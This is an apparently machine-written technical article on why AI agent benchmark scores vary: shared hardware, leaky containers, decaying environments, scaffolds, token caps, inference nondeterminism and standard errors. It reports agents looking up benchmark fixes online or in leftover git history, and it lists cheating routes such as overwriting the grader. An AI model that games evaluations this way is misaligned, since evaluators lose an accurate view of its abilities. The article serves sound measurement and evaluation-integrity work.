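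When attempts have a time limit, anything that slows them can lower the score, including delays unrelated to the agent. Gupta and colleagues point out that slow model responses and retries count against the same limit as problem-solving. Attempts that share a machine also share its network connection, which slows the software downloads that nearly every Terminal-Bench task needs. A team that reruns a few failed items on an idle cluster may therefore get better results than in the full run, even with identical settings.

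The record should therefore include concurrency, the number of attempts running at once, which is easy to overlook because the software often sets it. On METR's platform, Hawk, the default is normally 120 sandboxes for each agent model, up to a cap of 500. METR warns that running several models from one controlling machine can slow their items down. The operator of a copy of Hawk can also set ceilings that apply when a user omits a concurrency setting. The same configuration file can therefore result in 1,000 items of a task running in parallel on one copy and 100 on another.

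Evaluators can avoid the problem by reserving machines. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), which scores agents on how much they reduce a system's response time, used a dedicated host with fixed processor and memory limits and nothing else running during measurement. But few outside evaluators can reserve the computers that serve a closed model. Anthropic suggests running public coding evaluations at several times of day on several days, which averages out some of the variation.

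### Leftover files and internet access

A container image can accidentally include the solution to a task. SWE-bench and its successors give the agent an open-source project as it stood before a known bug was fixed. Some of their images also contained the project's later git history, including the fix. An agent with internet access can find the same fix on GitHub.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the effect for Cursor, which sells an AI code editor and trains its own coding model, Composer. Cursor ran SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, in its standard setup and in a stricter one. The stricter setup replaced the project's history with a single commit before the agent started and restored the original history only for scoring. It also blocked internet access except to approved package registries, so that agents could still install software.

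Gupta and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division ran a narrower comparison on the same benchmark. They disabled internet access throughout and removed only the later history.

| Source | Model | What changed | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | History and internet | 87.1 | 73.0 |
| Jain | Composer 2.5 | History and internet | 74.7 | 54.0 |
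| Gupta and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | History only | 57.5 | 50.6 |
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | History only | 59.9 | 56.6 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | History only | 54.6 | 53.7 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder Next | History only | 57.8 | 43.4 |

Cursor also had a model read the transcripts of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 in the standard setup. The model judged that the agent had found the fix online in 57% of attempts and in the git history in 9%. The agent had retrieved the answer in 63% of successful attempts, or about 55% of all items. But the score fell by only 14 points when Cursor blocked both sources, so the agent could apparently solve most of those items without looking up the answer. Counting lookups in transcripts would therefore greatly overstate how much lookups had raised the score.

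Cursor has a commercial interest in this result because it competes with the companies whose models it tested, and the article recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own. However, Cursor's own model, Composer, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and the company says it does not consider Composer's standard score reliable. The design also has limits. Blocking the internet removes documentation that a programmer could properly consult, and Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt. Cursor's images also predated a fix in which SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history from their own images.

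Broken tasks may account for part of the drop. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, many because their tests require details that the instructions don't mention. An agent that copies the original fix will pass these tests, but one that writes a different correct fix may fail.

The two teams disagree about Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor found a difference of less than one point after closing both routes, but Gupta and colleagues found a difference of almost seven points from the history alone. The teams used different scaffolds and prompts, and perhaps different images, but neither tested which of these caused the disagreement. Prompts can have a large effect. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6 27B scored 49.7% with the later history removed, 51.4% with it present and an ordinary prompt, and 66.8% with it present and a prompt to inspect it. How much a leaky image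 raises a score therefore depends on whether the agent looks for the leaked material.

The right amount of access depends on what the evaluation is for. A test of whether a model can repair a bug unaided should block known answers, so Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* allows no network access and deletes all repository history after the date of the bug report. A test of how well an agent uses everything available to a working programmer may need both network access and the full history. Evaluations that depend on web search cannot block it entirely. For tests with browsing, OpenAI (2025) blocked websites where it had seen models find answers and had another model check each attempt for cheating. Epoch AI notes that a list of blocked sites needs constant maintenance because copies of test items keep appearing on new ones.

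### Environments that decay

An item can change even after its image is pinned if it depends on anything outside the image. A package may disappear from its registry, a website may change its layout, or a public service may return different data. Twelve of the 28 tasks repaired for Terminal-Bench 2.1 had decayed in this way within months of release.

Decay usually makes items harder or impossible, but it can also raise scores. In a Terminal-Bench task about a LaTeX typesetting problem, a broken build left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong outputs. After the build was repaired, the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. A team that looks for decay only among items that every model fails would miss such cases.

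A better check is to rerun each item's reference solution regularly and see whether it still passes. This needs no calls to the tested model. *Benchmarks as Software* relied on it because cheaper AI reviewers, asked to identify decayed tasks, agreed with one another only slightly better than chance in some comparisons. However, the check can't detect when an item has become easier because someone published the answer on a web page, since the reference solution still works.

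The most reliable fix is to remove the outside dependency. In July 2025, OpenAI updated SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of freelance programming jobs, so that it no longer needed the internet, and said this eliminated "a primary source of variability in model performance". Terminal-Bench's maintainers pinned the dependencies they could not remove.

However, a frozen environment becomes less realistic over time. Programmers work with current packages and live websites, and an agent that handles stored copies well may struggle with those. An environment can also combine old and new software versions that don't match. Jain describes an item based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool. The item's container image had a later version of jq, in which the bug was already fixed. The agent could not reproduce the bug, worked out that it had already been fixed, and went looking for the fix.

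Live environments avoid some of these problems, but two runs a month apart are then different tests. OpenAI warns that its browsing results may not be perfectly reproducible, because ChatGPT and its API use different search systems and the search configuration may change over time. Frozen environments are better for comparing models released at different times. If the question requires live access, a team can run all the models in the same period and save the pages they retrieved, so that others can see what information each agent had.

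### Leaving out items that do not run

Sometimes a team cannot get an item to run at all. For this reason, OpenAI's April 2025 scores for o3 and o4-mini covered only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems. OpenAI had also left out 23 problems for GPT-4.1, and reported that counting them as failures would lower the score from 54.6% to 52.1%. If GPT-4.1 had solved all 23, it would have scored about 56.7%, so its score on the full benchmark could fall anywhere within a 4.6-point range.

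Other teams left out different items. Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but later repaired its setup and ran all 500. Epoch AI runs 484, because the other 16 have faults such as incompatible software versions or tests that need network access. It calculates that leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and expects a far smaller effect because other runs had solved 11 of the 16. The difference for GPT-5 Mini was 0.1 points, based on published results for the full set.

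Gupta and colleagues keep every item in the total and count infrastructure failures as wrong answers. On SWE-bench Pro, three of the 731 items never worked on Amazon's servers, which lowered the highest possible score by 0.41 percentage points. This makes scores slightly too low, but every model is scored on the same items. A team that prefers to exclude items should publish the identifiers of those items and the range of scores that including them could have produced.

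The choice mattered more as scores rose. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026, mainly because of contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The testing firm Vals AI had also stopped running it by September, when its *SWE-bench Verified* page listed final scores of 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% for the top three models. First and third place differed by four of the 500 problems, far fewer than the 23 that OpenAI had once left out.

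## Evaluation harnesses and agent scaffolds

Two teams that pin every version and give their agents identical computers can still present the test items to the model differently. The harness controls part of this presentation, and the scaffold controls the rest. Many papers on agents call both a "harness", which obscures the difference between software that runs a test and software that helps the model pass it.

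### What three harnesses standardise

UK AISI released Inspect as open-source software in April 2024. An Inspect task is a short Python program that combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer, and can also specify a sandbox. The solver, or scaffold, takes the current state of a dataset item (the messages so far, the available tools and any output) and returns an updated state, so users can chain solvers. For instance, one solver can add a system message and the next can call the model. The scorer then compares the final state with the item's target, such as the correct answer. All sandboxes accept the same commands for running programs and reading files, so the same solver can work in a local container or on a cluster.

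Because the interfaces between these parts are fixed, a team can replace one part and keep the rest. For example, it can run the same capture-the-flag items with two different agents without changing the flags or the grading. Inspect also manages parallel attempts, limits, the log and connections to model providers.

Users still make most of the choices that affect an agent's score. Inspect's built-in agent follows ReAct, a common pattern that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The user decides what instructions and tools the agent gets, how many answers it may submit, what happens when its history becomes too long for the model, and when to stop it. A report that names only Inspect therefore specifies almost nothing about the scaffold.

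EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, which produced LLaMA 65B's score of 48.8, has a narrower scope. A task is mainly a configuration file that specifies the dataset, the prompt and answer templates, and the type of request. The harness either has the model generate text or measures the probability the model assigns to a given text. The second method suits multiple-choice tests on open-weight models, but many closed services do not return the necessary probabilities.

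Harbor treats the agent as a finished product. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin et al., 2026) describes each Harbor item as an instruction, an environment, tests and a reference solution. Items do not specify how the agent should work, so Harbor can run a complete commercial program, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and apply the tests afterwards. Each benchmark and each agent needs only one connection to Harbor. In May 2026 Harbor supported more than 80 benchmarks and 22 agents, and connecting each benchmark directly to each agent would have required about 1,760 separate integrations.

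| | Inspect | Harbor | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of an item | Input, target, files | Instruction, environment, tests, reference solution | Text for a prompt template, expected answer |
| What attempts it | A solver, from one model call to a full agent | An agent program | Normally the model alone |
| Grading | String match, tests, a model or custom code | Tests, which may call a model | Comparison of probabilities or text |
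| Main choices left to the user | Instructions, tools, number of answers, limits, grader model | Agent and its version, reasoning effort, sandbox service | Number of worked examples, chat template, metric |

Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it responds, is easy to overlook because every provider has a default. Shi and colleagues kept the defaults, which meant medium effort for GPT-5.4. They warn that public leaderboards often report that model's results at extra-high effort.

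### How much the scaffold changes a score

Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly solves 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro with a common scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite this gap as evidence in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, but they took both scores from a leaderboard compiled by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The lower score originally came from SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboard, which runs every model with the same scaffold. The paper lists the two scores without margins of error or resource settings, and Gupta and colleagues found that leftover git history alone can shift scores on this benchmark by several points. The two setups may differ in more than the scaffold, so the scaffold may account for only part of the 9.5-point gap.

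*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) offers better-controlled comparisons of models. Its harness accepts any agent with a simple Python function that takes an item and returns a response. The team made 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

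The team compared a general-purpose scaffold with scaffolds built for two specific benchmarks. The specialised scaffolds did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-problem subset, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. The general-purpose scaffold was usually cheaper. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models scored higher with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models scored higher with SeeAct. A leaderboard that used only one of these two scaffolds would have favoured one company's models.

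Zhang, Xu and colleagues also quote gaps for individual models from this leaderboard, including 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model is not in the 2025 paper, so the figure probably comes from the public leaderboard, which its maintainers kept updating. On 50 problems, 34 points is a difference of 17 problems.

Public leaderboards show similar spreads. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) collected nine Terminal-Bench entries for Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different scaffold. Claude Code, the model developer's own scaffold, scored lowest. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that on the SWE-bench leaderboard, one model's scores typically spanned 15.6 points across scaffolds, while one scaffold's scores spanned 12.0 points across models. But repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points, so some of the spread has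 other causes.

| Model | Benchmark | Lower score (%) | Higher score (%) | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9 (SEAL) | 55.4 (Claude Code) | Morph's leaderboard |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34 (general-purpose) | 68 (SWE-Agent) | Holistic Agent Leaderboard |
| GPT-5, medium effort | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12 (general-purpose) | 46 (SWE-Agent) | Holistic Agent Leaderboard |
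| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench | 58.0 (Claude Code) | 79.8 (ForgeCode) | Terminal-Bench leaderboard |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 33.6 (lowest of nine) | 63.4 (highest of nine) | SWE-bench leaderboard |

Leaderboard entries come from different teams at different times, so an experiment with fixed conditions is stronger evidence. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web search and other tools. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 points on the harder questions. In predictions recorded beforehand, the researchers expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold, but on those questions the strongest Claude model gained the most from elaborate scaffolds. A design with several cooperating agents beat plain ReAct for Claude models but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5.

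Sometimes a scaffold does the work that the benchmark is supposed to test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali et al., 2026) describes such a case in its own benchmark, where agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. The models Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader contributed to the problem by checking the form of the answer but not its content. When the models had to do the work themselves and the grader compared their records with the true ones, scores for eight models ranged from zero to 0.974.

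A faulty scaffold can also make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. Kapoor and colleagues found that the instructions in AssistantBench, a web research test, were to return an empty answer if the agent could not find the information, while the scaffold's instructions were to answer and set a separate flag. Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer. The official scaffold for a customer-service benchmark included actual test items among its worked examples. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and then discarded the results.

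### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model when comparable frontier models attempt long tasks. Shi and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model with both a common scaffold, Terminus-2, and its developer's own scaffold. After adjusting statistically for differences in benchmark difficulty, they found a gap of 0.451 between the best and worst models on a scale from 0 to 1, about five times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds.

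Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of models. Shi and colleagues included small ones such as GPT-5 nano, which widened the range of estimated model effects. Among their three strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the estimates differ by only 0.106, little more than the scaffold effects.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose measuring the balance directly by running every model with every scaffold. The variance of the scores B then splits into three parts:

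Var(B) = Var over models of the mean across scaffolds + Var over scaffolds of the mean across models + interaction

The interaction between model and scaffold is large when a scaffold helps some models much more than others. Results from Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks that Shi and colleagues selected from 29 benchmarks, allow a rough calculation of its size.

| Model | Terminus-2 (%) | Other scaffold (%) |
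|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.5 | 28.0 (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.9 | 20.7 (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.0 | 13.4 (Gemini CLI) |
| GLM 5.2 | 9.8 | 8.5 (Claude Code) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.5 | 6.1 (Claude Code) |

For the top three models, differences between models account for about 73% of the variance in scores, the switch from Terminus-2 to the developer's own scaffold for 22%, and the interaction for 5%. These scores do not support the claim that the scaffold matters more than the model, but they are weak evidence because each comes from a single attempt at 82 tasks and the second column combines three different scaffolds. The shares would also change if the comparison included more specialised scaffolds, such as those at the top of Terminal-Bench's leaderboard. Because there is no general ratio between the two effects, a team must show that the scaffold did not cause a gain before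 crediting it to the model.

Average scores can also hide a scaffold's effects. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) also found that agents with similar accuracy on CORE-Bench failed in quite different ways, even when they used the same model.

### Parity tests for benchmarks in a new harness

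Most benchmarks come with their own scripts, and moving one into a shared harness can unintentionally change its scores. A parity test checks for this by running the same agent and model on the original and the new version. Shi and colleagues made this test part of building each adapter, a program that converts a benchmark to Harbor's format. They matched the tools, prompts, and generation and execution settings, and ran each version three times by default.

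For each version, the team reports the mean score and its standard error, which is the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. An adapter passes if the two means agree within a margin consistent with those errors. If it fails, the team debugs it and repeats the test. The team documents any unavoidable difference, for example when the benchmark depends on an unpredictable outside service.

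The test needs an agent that works with both the original benchmark and Harbor. If the original benchmark was written for plain prompting, the team added an agent to a copy of it. If the benchmark had a custom agent, the team moved that agent into Harbor. Some comparisons took two steps, first between the original and an older Terminal-Bench version, then between that version and Harbor. Small differences can add up over the two steps. For Aider Polyglot, a code-editing benchmark, the second step had only one run, so it has no standard error.

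Many parity tests also covered only a sample of a benchmark's tasks. Shi and colleagues used all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, but only 100 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 problems and ten of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce software vulnerabilities. With ten tasks, one changed outcome moves a run's score by ten percentage points.

As with Anthropic's test for resource limits, noisy results make this test easier to pass. If three runs of each version have a standard deviation of three points, each mean has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the difference between the means has a standard error of about 2.4 points. A real shift of four points could easily go unnoticed. A stricter test would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require enough runs to rule out anything larger.

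The work on the adapters also exposed faults in the benchmarks themselves, which Shi and colleagues group into five types.

| Type of fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Unstable environment | SpreadsheetBench relied on Windows-only software, so the team rebuilt its grading with LibreOffice |
| Inconsistent scoring | Timing varies so much in GSO, a test of making code faster, that 13 of 102 reference solutions fail |
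| Unstated assumptions | SWE-bench Pro's grader rejects reference patches that do not end with a new line |
| Failing reference solutions | SWE-bench Pro has 15 invalid reference patches and nine tasks whose reference solutions time out |
| Openings for cheating | An agent can look up a public dataset's answers, read answer files left in its container or overwrite the grader |

A parity test cannot detect a fault that both versions share, and it can miss one that affects only agents the test did not use. GAIA2, which simulates apps and their users, passed all 800 checks with reference solutions. Its parity test used the benchmark's own agent. Later runs used general agents such as Claude Code, which connect to the simulation differently, and human reviewers found that all four GAIA2 tasks they examined were impossible. The grader was waiting for events that the adapter never triggered, and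 one attempt ran for 36 hours. In another case, the adapter for MMAU, a test of audio understanding, gave agents a transcript instead of the recording, so they could not hear a speaker's emotion. A second parity test with a different kind of agent would help catch faults like the one in GAIA2.

### Token caps

Harnesses usually also cap the tokens an agent may use on each item. Early in 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. In mid-2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended this work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. The institute raised the token cap in steps and recorded how the results changed.

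On Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro, raising the token cap from one million to ten million improved performance by about 25%. In the institute's capture-the-flag tests, agents solved about 8% of tasks only with budgets of at least ten million tokens. Models completed one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, only with budgets of at least 30 million tokens.

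The cap has an even larger effect on time horizons, a measure of capability based on how long tasks take people. UK AISI measures the length of cybersecurity task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this length rises from roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens, so the cap also affects estimates of progress. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

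UK AISI estimates that the number of tokens a task needs grows in proportion to human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The institute has tested this relationship only in cybersecurity and software engineering, and it varied considerably between tasks. A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for judging danger. Extra tokens don't always help, however. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

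Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, which seems to conflict with this. However, reasoning effort affects how much a model reasons at each step, while a token cap limits how many steps the agent can take. The models they tested were also older, and UK AISI found that older models benefit less from larger budgets.

UK AISI recommends reporting a curve of performance against tokens instead of a single score. One run can cover several token caps if the log records how many tokens the agent had used when it solved each item. For example, a run capped at 50 million tokens also gives the score at 2.5 million. This works only if the agent does not adjust its pace to the limit. Harbor-Index tells agents how much time they have, and an agent given an hour may spend its first ten minutes differently from one given only ten minutes.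 Reports also need to specify which tokens count, because agents typically resend their growing history to the model at every step.

### One common scaffold or the best one for each model

Testing models on a common scaffold rules out scaffold differences as an explanation for a gap between their scores. Epoch AI recommends a simple one, mini-SWE-agent, for comparing models on coding tasks. But a common scaffold still favors some models over others, as the split between Claude and OpenAI models on Online Mind2Web shows. Terminus-2 gives agents only a command line, without built-in image or web tools, which puts a model trained to use such tools at a disadvantage. Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider a fixed scaffold valid but point out that the resulting ranking holds only for that scaffold.

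Developers and governments run safety evaluations for a different purpose: to learn what a model could do for a determined attacker. An attacker could choose a better scaffold and spend more on tokens, so a low score from a weak scaffold could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. In November 2024, UK AISI launched a bounty for new agent scaffolds to help it assess dangerous capabilities.

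Nobody can show that a scaffold is the best possible. If evaluators spent months improving the scaffold for one model and a day on another, the resulting ranking would partly reflect their effort. If they tune a scaffold on the test items, the score may not carry over to new tasks. A developer's own scaffold does not always produce the highest score for its model either. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% on Terminal-Bench with Anthropic's Claude Code, 62.9% with Terminus-2 and 79.8% with ForgeCode, a scaffold from another company.

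One compromise is to report both a common-scaffold score and the best score found. This works fairly well on Harbor-Index, where GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rank in the same order on both scores, which makes the ranking more credible. The size of GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.8 is less certain, since it is three tasks with the common scaffold, Terminus-2, and six with the developers' own scaffolds. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6 did better with Terminus-2 than with Claude Code, so their common-scaffold scores were also the best found.

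Terminal-Bench shows how the compromise can fail. A team that tried only Terminus-2 and Claude Code would have reported 62.9% as Opus 4.6's best score, 17 points below ForgeCode's result. The higher of two scores is still a lower limit on what the model can do. To let readers judge how far to trust the score, the team should list the scaffolds it tried, the items it used for tuning and the token cap, and say whether performance was still rising at that cap.

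One common scaffold may not be enough for the comparison either. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measured how well model rankings agree across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It estimated agreement at 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard but 0.151 for Online Mind2Web, where the uncertainty range was wide (0.004 to 0.577). The paper therefore recommends using several scaffolds when the aim is to evaluate the model itself. A single scaffold would probably give much the same ranking as several on CORE-Bench Hard, but its ranking could be misleading on Online Mind2Web.

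Testing each extra scaffold means paying for another full set of runs. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected the run to cost about $20,000. With a limited budget, it makes sense to run every model with a cheap common scaffold and save the search for a better one, and the largest token budgets, for models that might be close to dangerous capabilities. A decision about whether such a model is safe to release should rest on its highest credible score from any scaffold, even if that score is useless for ranking it against other models.

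## Random variation and changes in the model service

Two runs usually give different scores even when they use the same items, code, containers, scaffold and token cap. Part of the difference is random, and a team can measure that part by repeating attempts. The provider may also have changed its service without changing the model's name, which a team will notice only if it checks.

### Why identical requests get different answers

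For each position in its output, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software converts the logits z into probabilities and draws the next token at random. At temperature T, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token. At temperature 0 the software takes the token with the highest logit, so identical requests should give identical answers. In practice they often don't, because computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

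The order of additions changes because servers process many customers' requests together in a batch. GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, divide the work differently depending on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in its batch, two parts of the GPU each add one pair, giving (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each part adds whole rows from left to right, giving ((a + b) + c) + d. The two sums can differ in their last digits. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to change which one the software picks, and all later tokens are then based on different text.

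Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrated the effect in September 2025. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company points out that the kernels involved give the same result every time for the same batch, but the batch varies with how many other people are using the server. The variation therefore doesn't come from the GPU's parallel parts finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation.

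The company's remedy was a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller Qwen model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

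The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut throughput by up to 74%. Their system recovers much of the lost speed by keeping most of the fast kernels and padding batches to a fixed size while the model generates text. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch then has to use the slower kernels. The paper suggests this may be why operators mostly reserve deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

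Serving software can also produce inconsistent results in modes meant to be deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs. They compared logits bit by bit while varying the batch, how the software split up the prompt and how it reused earlier computations. vLLM's mode passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but both programs' modes had mismatches in every category with Gemma 3 4B. Vosti, the team's own formally verified engine, passed all 5,488 comparisons but was slower than the programs' default modes.

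Such guarantees usually hold only for one setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude from theirs any changes in hardware, kernel version, number format and how a model is split across GPUs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of GPUs can change responses at temperature 0, especially those of reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

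A team that hosts an open-weight model can therefore make the model's side of a run repeatable if it accepts slower inference and keeps its hardware and software fixed. This works even at temperatures above 0 if the team also fixes the random seed for each request. An outside user of a closed model can only measure the variation, because the provider chooses the kernels and other customers' requests determine the batch.

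### How much agents' scores vary

Small differences can compound over an agent's many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 problems. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The table gives the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

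| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral 2 | nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral 2 | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation in any of the six pairs, and three of the standard deviations at that setting were above 1.5 points. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the apparent increases may be due to chance. Temperature 0 had a much clearer effect on some scores. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% with nano-agent at its suggested temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, so a team that chose temperature 0 to make its results more repeatable would have measured a much lower score without reducing the variation.

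The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the transcript. In two attempts at temperature 0 to fix a bug in Django, a web framework, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first attempt, it looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

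A model's average score can stay stable across runs while its results on individual items change. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs of GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the items in at least one run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reset the environment to an identical state before each run, and one model's score on one item still ranged from 0 to 0.679.

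### Calculating the standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variation caused by the choice of items from the variation between attempts at the same item. Suppose that a model has a true success rate on each item, which it would reach over very many attempts. B is the variance of these rates between items, and W is the average variance of single attempts within an item. For n independent items with K attempts each,

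variance of the mean score = B/n + W/(nK)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. The variance includes both terms if the score is used to estimate performance on similar items that are not in the test. If a second team only reruns the same items, B/n is left out, because both teams face the same mix of easy and hard items.

For example, an evaluation of a model that succeeds in 60% of its attempts might have n = 200, B = 0.16 and W = 0.08. With one attempt per item, the standard error is √(0.24/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points, for new items and √(0.08/200) = 0.020, or 2.0 points, for a rerun of the same items. Five attempts per item reduce the rerun's standard error to √(0.08/1,000) = 0.009, or 0.9 points.

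The second team's score varies too, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.0 × √2, or 2.8 points. About 95% of pairs of runs would be within 5.5 points of each other, so a four-point gap would not show that the second team had done anything differently. If both teams made five attempts per item, that range would shrink to about 2.5 points, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce a four-point gap.

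These values are realistic for agents. On 500 items, a W of 0.08 gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs, which is within the range Bjarnason and colleagues observed.

A team needs at least two attempts per item to estimate B and W separately. It estimates W by calculating the variance of the K scores on each item, with K − 1 as the divisor, and averaging these variances across items. It estimates B by calculating the variance of the items' average scores and subtracting W/K, the part due to random variation between attempts.

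Treating all the attempts as independent is an easy mistake. In the example with five attempts per item, it would give a standard error of √(0.24/1,000), or 1.5 points, when the correct standard error for new items is 3.0 points. Such errors may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing which found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

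Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce W. In his example, a model's chance of answering true-or-false questions correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. W falls from 1/6 to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and extra attempts can no longer reduce it. For questions with a one-token answer, it is better to use the model's probability of the correct token as the score, if the provider reveals it. This removes W without changing the model's behaviour, but it does not work for agents or for answers that need a chain of reasoning.

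### Paired comparisons and related items

When two models attempt the same items, a team should analyse the difference between their scores on each item. Models tend to find the same items hard, and subtraction removes that shared part. If C is the covariance between the two models' true success rates, then

variance of the difference = (B₁ + B₂ − 2C + W₁/K₁ + W₂/K₂) / n

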